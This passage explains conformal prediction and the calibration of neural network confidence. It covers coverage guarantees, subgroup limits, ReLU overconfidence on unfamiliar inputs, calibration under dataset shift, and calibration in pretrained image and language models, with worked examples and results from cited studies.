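An overall error rate doesn't show which answers are doubtful. Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible answers, or an interval for a number, and guarantees how often these contain the true value. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain for classifiers as follows:

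1. Train the network, then leave it unchanged.
2. For each of n calibration cases, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class.
3. Sort the scores. For 90% coverage, find the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new input, include every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration cases, q is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85. An image with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 then gets a set of two classes, because only two of its probabilities reach 0.15. An image whose top class has a probability of 0.97 gets a set of one.

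For numerical predictions, the score can be the size of the error, |y − μ(x)|, and the interval is then μ(x) ± q, which has the same width for every input. Dividing the error by the network's predicted standard deviation σ(x) gives intervals of μ(x) ± q σ(x), which are wider where the network predicts larger errors. In the earlier regression with 100 examples and 50 parameters, new errors were √3 times as large as predicted. With plenty of calibration data, q for a 95% interval would be about 3.4 instead of the usual 1.96. Rescaling the error bars on held-out data gives the same answer in that case, but conformal prediction doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve.

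The coverage guarantee holds for any network, however overconfident. Suppose a classifier gets 15% of cases wrong, and in those cases gives the true class a probability of at most 0.001. More than a tenth of the scores are then at least 0.999, so q is at least 0.999 and the sets include every class with a probability of 0.001 or more. The sets reach the guaranteed coverage, but they may be too large to be very useful.

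### Why the coverage is guaranteed

The proof depends only on how the new case's score, which is still unknown, ranks among the n calibration scores. If all n + 1 cases come from the same source and the network trained on none of them, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 (ignoring ties, which can only raise the coverage).

Let k be the position of q, which is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, where α is the accepted error rate. The set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no larger than q. This happens when the new score ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1, so

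coverage = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so without ties the coverage is also not much higher than the target.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. It fails if the calibration set contains ten scans from each of 100 patients and the new scan comes from a different patient, because each calibration scan shares a patient with nine others and the new scan shares a patient with none. Using one scan per patient would restore the guarantee but leave only 100 calibration cases. Distribution shift also breaks the assumption.

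### What small calibration sets cost

With too few calibration cases, position k lies beyond the end of the list. For a 95% interval with 18 cases, k is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, rounded up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. Barber, Candès and colleagues treat q as infinite in this case, so the interval includes every number (*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, 2019). A finite interval needs at least 9 cases at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

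A finite interval can still be unreliable. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that someone might have drawn, but in practice there is only one. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage that a particular calibration set produces follows a Beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = α(n + 1), rounded down

For a 90% target, its standard deviation is:

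| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points |

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues calculate that about 46% of calibration sets with 100 cases give less than 90% coverage, and about 10% give less than 86%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

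When 1,000 cases aren't available, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose guaranteeing, with a chosen level of confidence, that coverage is at least a chosen minimum. With 100 cases, using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st gives 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. Average coverage then rises to about 95%, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals become about a fifth wider. With fewer than 29 cases, even the largest score can't provide this guarantee. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe the same kind of adjustment in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* and note that it requires independent cases, not merely exchangeable ones.

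Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data by using every labelled case for both training and calibration, but it has to retrain the network for each possible answer to each new input. With 100 classes, one image would require 100 training runs. The method's average coverage is still guaranteed, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with an unsuitable score, coverage can be zero for almost a share α of datasets. Methods based on cross-validation need far fewer training runs, but with a 90% target, they guarantee only about 80% coverage.

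Unlabelled data may also help. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) reports that small labelled calibration sets make coverage unstable and prediction sets larger, and proposes adding unlabelled cases to the calibration set. Computing a score normally requires the true label, so the scores of these extra cases must be estimated, and the rank argument alone doesn't guarantee coverage with estimated scores.

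### Coverage can fail for a subgroup

Coverage of 90% over a population doesn't mean 90% for every group in it. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which the sets meet the guarantee exactly by always containing the true answer for a group that makes up 90% of people and never containing it for the other 10%. Temperature scaling had a similar problem with scans from two machines, where the confidences were right on average but wrong for each machine.

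The same can happen with sets of different sizes. A physician may trust a set that contains only one diagnosis, but such sets could be right less than 90% of the time if larger sets are right often enough to bring the overall rate up to 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size.

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for every individual input. Before Barber and colleagues took up the question, researchers had proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of the proof that goes roughly as follows. For any input x and any answer y, however absurd, there could be a second population identical to the real one except that one case in a billion is exactly x with the answer y. If no case in the real population is exactly x, then y is always the right answer for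 x in the second population, so a method with this guarantee must include y in its set of answers for x at least 90% of the time there.

But samples from the two populations are almost always indistinguishable, because only about one in a million samples of 1,000 cases from the second would contain the odd case. The method must therefore include y in its interval for x almost as often in the real population as in the second, and the difference shrinks to zero as the odd case is made rarer. Since y could be any number, the interval for x must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

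Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage for every subgroup that contains at least 10% of the population. A simple way to provide it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would be 0.5% of the population and so at most 5% of the subgroup. If errors follow a bell curve, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, and keeping them finite takes at least 199 calibration cases. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can provide this guarantee with essentially shorter intervals.

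The guarantee is achievable if the groups are specified in advance. For groups that don't overlap, calculating a separate q for each is enough. This works well for a few large groups, but dividing 100 calibration cases equally among ten groups leaves 10 in each, too few for a finite 95% interval. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues give each input the widest interval required by any sufficiently large group that contains it.

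Groups could also be defined by similarity, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. A guarantee for such groups needs far more labelled cases than the inputs have dimensions. Barber and colleagues show that if the number of dimensions is more than twice the total number of labelled cases, a slightly stronger form of the promise again requires intervals as wide as those for arbitrary subgroups. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so if one treats these as continuous, the result applies to datasets of up to 1,535 images.

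Recent work mostly looks for compromises. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method that achieves approximate coverage at each input by assuming that the scores follow a mixture of distributions. Localised methods calibrate mainly on cases similar to the new one. According to *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026), this leaves few effective calibration cases for each input, so the size of the prediction set can depend heavily on which cases were used for calibration.

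### How temperature scaling changes the sets

Since the coverage guarantee holds for any network, fitting a temperature first doesn't affect it, provided that the temperature and q come from separate data. It can, however, change the size of the sets. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, compared three ways of scoring classes:

- LAC is the method described above, which includes each class whose probability exceeds a threshold.
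- APS adds classes in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold. It aims for more even coverage of easy and hard inputs.
- RAPS adds a penalty to APS that discourages large sets.

The table gives the average number of classes in a set for 90% coverage, before and after temperature scaling. It also shows how far coverage was from 90% in the worst 5% of classes. All the fitted temperatures were above 1.

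| Dataset and network | Measure | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Set size | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| | Gap in the worst classes | 13.9 → 12.9 points | 12.6 → 9.0 points | 11.7 → 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Set size | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| | Gap in the worst classes | 23.1 → 23.9 points | 16.0 → 13.8 points | 17.6 → 15.2 points |
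| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Set size | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |
| | Gap in the worst classes | 11.1 → 11.2 points | 5.0 → 2.4 points | 4.8 → 2.6 points |

Correcting the network's overconfidence made the APS sets over 70% larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but also made coverage more even between classes. It hardly changed LAC, which has the smallest sets and the least even coverage. (LAC's average is below 1 on CIFAR-10 because the network is right more than 90% of the time, so the method can leave some sets empty and still reach its target.)

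An example shows why APS sets grow when the temperature rises. Suppose the threshold comes from a hard image with probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, whose true class is the third. The threshold is then the sum of the first three, 0.85. An easy image with probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 needs only one class to reach it. At a temperature of 2, the threshold falls to 0.746. But the easy image's top probability falls much further, from 0.90 to 0.61, so it now needs three classes. Dabah and Tirer prove that raising the temperature above 1 always lowers the APS threshold. They explain that the sets grow because the higher temperature affects typical images more than the hard ones that determine the threshold.

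A temperature below 1 should have the opposite effect. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), a study with few training images, likewise found that the effect on set size depended on whether the fitted temperature raised or lowered confidence. Coverage usually changed by less than one percentage point. A small network with LAC and temperature scaling produced sets averaging 1.70 classes at 90% coverage and 1.11 at 80%.

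Dabah and Tirer suggest using two temperatures, one for the confidence shown to people and another for the prediction sets, chosen to balance the size of the sets against even coverage. The second temperature must also be chosen on different data from those that determine q. With a few hundred labelled cases, that may leave too few for a stable q. LAC may then be the more practical choice, since it gains little from a second temperature.

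## What happens on inputs unlike the training data?

Calibration can correct a network's confidence only on the kind of data in the calibration set. In use, a network may receive scans from a new machine, photographs taken in fog, or pictures that belong to none of its classes. Its accuracy usually falls on such inputs, but its confidence often falls much less. For one common type of network, confidence approaches 1 as inputs move further from the training data.

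### Why confidence rises with distance

Many networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, which means it divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this structure can produce high confidence on inputs very far from the training data.

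Multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

z_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k no longer change. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of the others by an amount proportional to α, and the softmax gives it a probability that approaches 1.

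The theorem requires v_k to differ between classes in every region, which Hein and colleagues expect of any normally trained network. It does not apply to the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest v_k · x. It covers convolutional and residual networks, but not networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals for each input separately. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024) that this rescaling keeps the logits bounded. But bounded logits can still be large, and a difference of 10 between the logits of two classes already gives a confidence of 0.99995.

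Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect. A temperature of 2 halves the logit differences, so the network reaches the same confidence at roughly twice the distance.

The conclusion is weaker for images because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. But when Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until each network they had trained was 99.9% confident, the median multiplier was only 1.5 for handwritten digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. The theorem doesn't cover the resulting images, but the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

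Some other classifiers become less confident far from the training data. A radial basis function network computes its logits by adding up contributions from the training examples, and each contribution shrinks as the input gets farther from that example. Far from all of them, the logits approach zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

### A variance that grows with distance

An ordinary network treats its trained weights as certainly right, even for inputs where the data say little about them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied what happens if one puts a bell curve around the weights, as the Laplace approximation does. For two classes, with a bell curve around the last layer only, the averaged prediction has a confidence of about σ(|z|), where

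z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is the list of features that the last layer receives, μ the trained weights of that layer, and Σ the table of their variances and covariances. The numerator is the ordinary logit, and φᵀΣφ is the variance of that logit. Far from the data, doubling the features doubles the numerator but also nearly doubles the square root, so z levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the confidence in the limit is at most

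σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ) )

where λ is the smallest variance that Σ gives to any direction of the weights. A similar limit holds when the bell curve covers all layers.

For a network with a single feature and a trained weight of 1, the formula gives these confidences:

| Feature value | Ordinary network | Temperature of 2 | Weight variance 0.1 | Weight variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.727 | 0.700 |
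| 5 | 0.993 | 0.924 | 0.972 | 0.821 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.829 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.831 |

The guarantee is only that confidence stays below 1, and with a weight variance of 0.1, confidence still reaches 0.994. A larger variance lowers that limit, but it also lowers confidence on inputs like the training data.

Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks to separate two easily confused classes, then tested them on noise images multiplied by 100. For a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on the noise was 98.9% with the ordinary network, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% with the Bayesian last layer, close to the minimum of 50%. For a pair of handwritten digits, the Bayesian layer lowered confidence on the noise from 100% to 67.5%, but it also lowered confidence on ordinary test digits from 99.9% to 79.4%. Digit classifiers rarely make mistakes, so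 the network was almost certainly badly underconfident on those test digits. The noise test also favored the Bayesian layer, because they had used unscaled noise to choose the width of the bell curve.

The theorems cover only two classes. In tests with ten classes, the Bayesian last layer lowered confidence on scaled noise from 98.7% to 17.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100% to 99.9% for the handwritten-digit network. A version that covered all layers lowered the digit network's confidence to 55.6%, but took over 20 times as long to make predictions as the last-layer version.

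### Training on outliers

A more direct approach is to show the network unfamiliar inputs during training and penalise it for being confident about them. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and added the logarithm of the network's confidence on them to the loss. In a second version, they first altered each noise image slightly, in whatever way raised the network's confidence most. These are the average confidences of the CIFAR-10 networks, for which 10% means equal probabilities:

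| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

The training hardly affected accuracy. It lowered confidence on noise and, less predictably, on house numbers, but not on photographs of other objects. These photographs resemble the training images more than noise does, and they are what a photo classifier is most likely to receive by mistake.

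A method called Outlier Exposure uses real photographs as outliers, which should be closer to such cases. But the theorem about ReLU networks still applies after training on outliers. In a two-dimensional example from Rashid and colleagues, the confidence of a network trained with Outlier Exposure fell just outside the data but rose again further out.

Their own method adds a class for unknown inputs and gives it a logit that must eventually win:

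z_unknown = w · φ² + b, with every weight in w positive

The logit for the unknown class grows with the squares of the features φ, while the ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features. Suppose there is one feature, the strongest ordinary logit is 2φ, and the unknown class's logit is 0.1φ² − 5. At φ = 5 the logits are 10 and −2.5, so the network predicts the ordinary class. At φ = 30 they are 60 and 85, so it outputs "unknown". Rashid and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every direction in a ReLU network. The proof covers only inputs very far from the training data. For closer inputs, the result depends on which outliers the network was trained on.

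### Corrupted photographs

Most shifts in practice are less extreme. The classes stay the same, but the pictures are blurred, darker or from a different camera. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of methods under such conditions. They applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. The table gives the median ECE over the corrupted test sets, and the ECE that the worst quarter of them exceeded:

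| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Test-time dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped, but much less under strong corruption than under mild corruption. The temperature is fitted so that confidence matches accuracy on clean images, and the method doesn't lower confidence further when accuracy drops. The members of an ensemble can disagree more about a corrupted image than about a clean one, which lowers the confidence of their averaged prediction. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't have this effect, so the ensemble's benefit doesn't come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

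The ranking was different for networks that predict clicks on advertisements, which Ovadia and colleagues also tested by replacing a growing share of the input categories with random ones. The median ECE was 9.7% for a single network, 10.0% for the ensemble and 11.3% after temperature scaling, so temperature scaling made calibration somewhat worse. All these networks date from 2019, and artificial corruptions may be a poor guide to real changes in data.

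### New hospitals and new cameras

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied mostly natural shifts between training and test data in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks. The test data included chest X-rays from another hospital, tissue slides with a different stain and wildlife photographs from new locations. They tested every combination of five training losses and ten methods for correcting confidence after training.

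Without correction after training, networks trained from scratch with both label smoothing and an entropy penalty were the best calibrated on the shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. In two of them, their expected calibration error (ECE) was half that of networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Neither method was as reliable alone. With correction after training, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy.

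The corrections that performed best all included some images unrelated to the task in their calibration sets. These were photographs of textures, labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. About one such image for every ten ordinary ones worked well. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data. The texture photographs helped even with medical scans, which look nothing like them.

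An example suggests why the appearance of the unrelated images matters so little. Suppose a two-class network gives all its answers with the same confidence and gets 80 of 100 calibration cases right, so the fitted temperature sets its confidence to 0.80. Adding 10 unrelated images that each count as half right lowers the fitted confidence to 85/110, or 0.77. With 100 classes, each unrelated image counts as only 1% right, and the fitted confidence is 0.73. Because the same temperature applies to every image, it lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. This helps on shifted data, where networks tend to be overconfident, but it can make them underconfident on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on the original kind of data.

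Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated on shifted data than their members, whichever correction they used. Calibrating each member before averaging worked best on shifted data, but calibrating the average usually worked best on familiar data. Rahaman and Thiery found that averages of calibrated networks are underconfident, which probably cancels some of the overconfidence under shift. This underconfidence would also explain why including unrelated images in the calibration set often made ensembles worse, even though it helped single networks.

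Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated on both kinds of data than networks trained from scratch, and they too benefited from the unrelated images.

### Clouds over satellite images

Good calibration on clean data can disappear under a severe shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its features for four tasks, such as recognising types of land use from above. Then they added artificial clouds to the test images.

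On clean images, the average ECE was 3.4% for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures and 3.8% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. At the middle of five cloud strengths, accuracy across all encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and almost all the encoders were overconfident. At that strength, temperature scaling slightly raised the ECE, from 40.0% to 40.3% for the satellite and aerial group and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the other group.

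The classifiers were already close to calibrated on the 400 clean images used to fit temperature scaling, so the best temperature must have been close to 1 and scaling could have changed their confidence very little. The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images also gave almost no indication of their ranking under cloud.

Ensembles helped only a little, and for one encoder they raised the ECE at the highest cloud strength. The members of each ensemble shared one encoder and differed only in their linear classifiers, so their predictions could vary much less than those of the separately trained networks in the 2019 comparison. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that averages over functions, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

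Discarding the least confident 10% of answers didn't solve the problem either. It stopped improving accuracy as the clouds thickened, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence.

Lehmann and colleagues suspect that the satellite encoders were worse because their features changed too little when clouds appeared, so nothing in the classifier's input indicated a problem. The evidence is a correlation, and one satellite encoder with equally stable features was the least overconfident of all. The clouds were also synthetic, and fully fine-tuning the encoders might give different results.

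### Why tests on familiar data miss the problem

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on artificial data with known true probabilities. The inputs were points on a plane, with two overlapping classes spread around the centre. Four methods used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with a loss that encourages disagreement, test-time dropout, and evidential learning, in which one network outputs a distribution over probabilities. The other two were a Gaussian process and a mixture model that estimates how densely each class fills the plane.

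All six models were fairly well calibrated on test points from the same distribution as the training data. Far outside that data, the neural networks mostly assigned one class a probability close to 1, with uncertainty close to zero. The Gaussian process assigned probabilities near 0.5, with high uncertainty. The mixture model's uncertainty was also high, though its probabilities drifted away from 0.5 as the amount of training data increased.

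Near-certainty is sometimes justified. In the sparse outskirts of one dataset, the networks' probabilities almost matched the true ones, but nothing in their output showed that few examples supported the answer. A further test with two identical classes, where the right probability is 0.5 everywhere, made this clearer. The two ensembles and dropout gave distant points probabilities that varied greatly with the training settings. Evidential learning could give 0.5, but still with almost no uncertainty. Replacing the ReLU with a bounded function helped only sometimes.

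Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three simple datasets. Their explanation of why calibration tests miss the problem is more general, because it rests on a simple estimate. Suppose that s of N training cases of a certain kind belong to the first class. The observed share is s/N. Bayesian averaging, as in the earlier coin-toss example, gives (s + 1)/(N + 2) instead:

| Training cases of this kind | In the first class | Observed share | Bayesian estimate |
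|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.500 |

A test set from the same source consists almost entirely of cases like those in the first row, where the two estimates agree. The estimates differ where evidence is missing, but such cases are too rare to change an average much. If one test case in 10,000 is unfamiliar, even a 50-point gap between confidence and accuracy on those cases changes the ECE by at most 0.005 points.

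A larger test set from the same source would do little to reveal overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks that give identical outputs on all familiar inputs have the same ECE, fitted temperature and prediction sets, even if only one of them is certain about everything else. Telling them apart requires inputs from outside the training distribution. Since nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar input in advance, Grefsrud and colleagues suggest separately estimating how common inputs like the new one were in the training data. Lehmann and colleagues point to detectors that use a network's internal features instead of its confidence. Such a detector can flag an unfamiliar image for review, but it is still unclear whether its signal can also produce calibrated probabilities.

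## Are large pretrained image and language models still overconfident?

Many are, but the overconfidence seen in 2017 no longer appears in every model. Some large image models are underconfident on images like their training data. Language models are often fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, but later training tends to make them overconfident. Among models tested in 2026, one was underconfident across a whole benchmark, while another made 11 times as many errors as its stated confidence implied.

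### Image models up to 2021

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several of the newest families, including vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Those two families do not use convolutions (small pattern detectors that slide across the image).

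Within most families, larger models had a somewhat higher ECE after temperature scaling but were more accurate. On shifted images, however, larger models were better calibrated.

The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet-based model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More images improved accuracy, but the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. The last stage of training used the same ImageNet photographs each time, so the comparison doesn't show whether more data for the task itself would affect calibration.

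Neither size nor pretraining fully explained the differences between model families, so the researchers suspected the architecture. But the families also differed in how they were trained, for example on labels, hashtags or captions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture either.

### Underconfidence on ImageNet

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner tested three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, against a ResNet and two older transformers. The newer models had the highest accuracy on ImageNet and also the highest ECE. This compares ConvNeXt with the older vision transformer:

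| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |

Unlike the overconfident networks of 2017, ConvNeXt was underconfident. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%, which implies 2,320 errors per 10,000 images, but it made only about 1,380.

Temperature scaling corrected most of this by raising confidence.

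### Why shift made the newer models look better

Since shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, it can bring an underconfident model closer to calibration. Suppose blurring the test images has these effects:

| Images | Accuracy | Original confidence | Confidence after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 77% | 86% |
| Blurred | 70% | 68% | 78% |

Before calibration, blurring the images shrinks the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 9 points to 2, although the model makes more than twice as many mistakes. Calibration removes the gap on ordinary images but leaves the model overconfident by 8 points on blurred ones.

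Hekler and colleagues applied 19 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. As the corruption got stronger, the newer models' ECE fell while the older models' ECE rose. They also tested the models on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet photographs. On this set, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

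Calibrating on ordinary images increased calibration error under severe shift. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth corruption strength and by 3.4 points at the fifth. Three other, more elaborate corrections also did harm at these strengths. For ConvNeXt, calibration still helped on ImageNet-V2 but worsened results on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them.

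Only part of the newer models' apparent robustness therefore comes from two errors that cancel. Their confidence also rose less relative to their accuracy than the older models' did, and their ECE under severe shift remained lower even after calibration.

### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues next fine-tuned four of the designs on medical images:

| Dataset | Images | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
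| Children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types |
| Retina scans | 109,309 | Four classes |

The two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Minderer and colleagues had suggested the reverse for ordinary photographs. The ultrasound result is the least certain, because its test set is only part of the 780 images.

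Hekler and colleagues tested shift only on the skin images, using 15 kinds of corruption. The familiar relationship returned, with ECE rising with the error rate for ConvNeXt and BEiT as well as for the older designs. They conclude that the behaviour on ImageNet came from the training, particularly from pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and not from the designs.

That is plausible, since the same designs behaved differently after different training. But the switch to skin images also changed the task, the number of classes and the amount of data. The study couldn't separate the effects of architecture, the size and variety of the pretraining data, and training methods such as augmentation and regularisation. Softened labels are one possible cause, because label smoothing and strong mixup both made smaller networks underconfident. Separating these effects would require training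 large models many times, changing one factor at a time.

### Three kinds of confidence in a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B, just as a softmax probability does for an image classifier.

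This doesn't work for free-form answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "1912", "In 1912" and "It sank in 1912" begin with different tokens but mean the same thing. Instead, one can ask the question 50 times, group the responses by meaning, and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean 1912, the confidence is 0.7. The model is calibrated in this sense if the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its share is 0.7.

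The model can also state its confidence in words, for example "I am 90% sure". It generates this number the same way as the rest of its text, so the number needn't match either of the other two measures. Users of commercial models often have only the stated number, because many providers don't reveal token probabilities.

### What pretraining achieves and later training disturbs

Researchers often cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that pretrained models have well-calibrated token probabilities and that reinforcement learning makes them less well calibrated. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict existing text, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn a higher reward for its own responses.

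In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested whether the same holds for the meaning of whole answers. They ran over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, and sampled 50 responses to each question. Pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, and their calibration didn't noticeably depend on size.

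To explain this, Nakkiran and colleagues extend the earlier argument, about rescaling logits, to whole answers. They proved that a model's answers are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of their confidence can lower its loss. Pretraining should find a loss-lowering adjustment if it is easy to learn, and it is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its possible answers before it writes the first token. They have only partly proved that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, but an experiment supports the claim. They trained small add-ons to predict the models' answer distributions, and calibration was better where the add-ons succeeded.

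Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition, because the model usually can't predict its answer to a hard maths problem before working through it. Pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident on maths. For example, suppose 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The confidence in the most common answer is 0.6, but if most questions look like this, that answer is almost always right.

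Models trained further after pretraining were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning on example responses with cross-entropy left calibration fairly good, but further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses made it much worse. This may be because the second method doesn't use a proper scoring rule. Although this is only one family, it shows that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily harm calibration.

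These results are for responses sampled at a temperature of 1. Mattei and Loureiro note that people mostly set a language model's temperature by hand to control how varied its text is. A lower temperature can make the 50 responses agree more often without making the most common one more accurate, so the model may not be as well calibrated at lower temperatures.

### Why a reward for right answers encourages guessing

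Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so a guess is always the better choice. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states 99% confidence or 10%.

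Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a squared error from the usual reward:

reward = r − (q − r)²

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the squared error averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from p gives

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears only when q = p, so the model earns most by stating the true probability. For an answer that is right 60% of the time:

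| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

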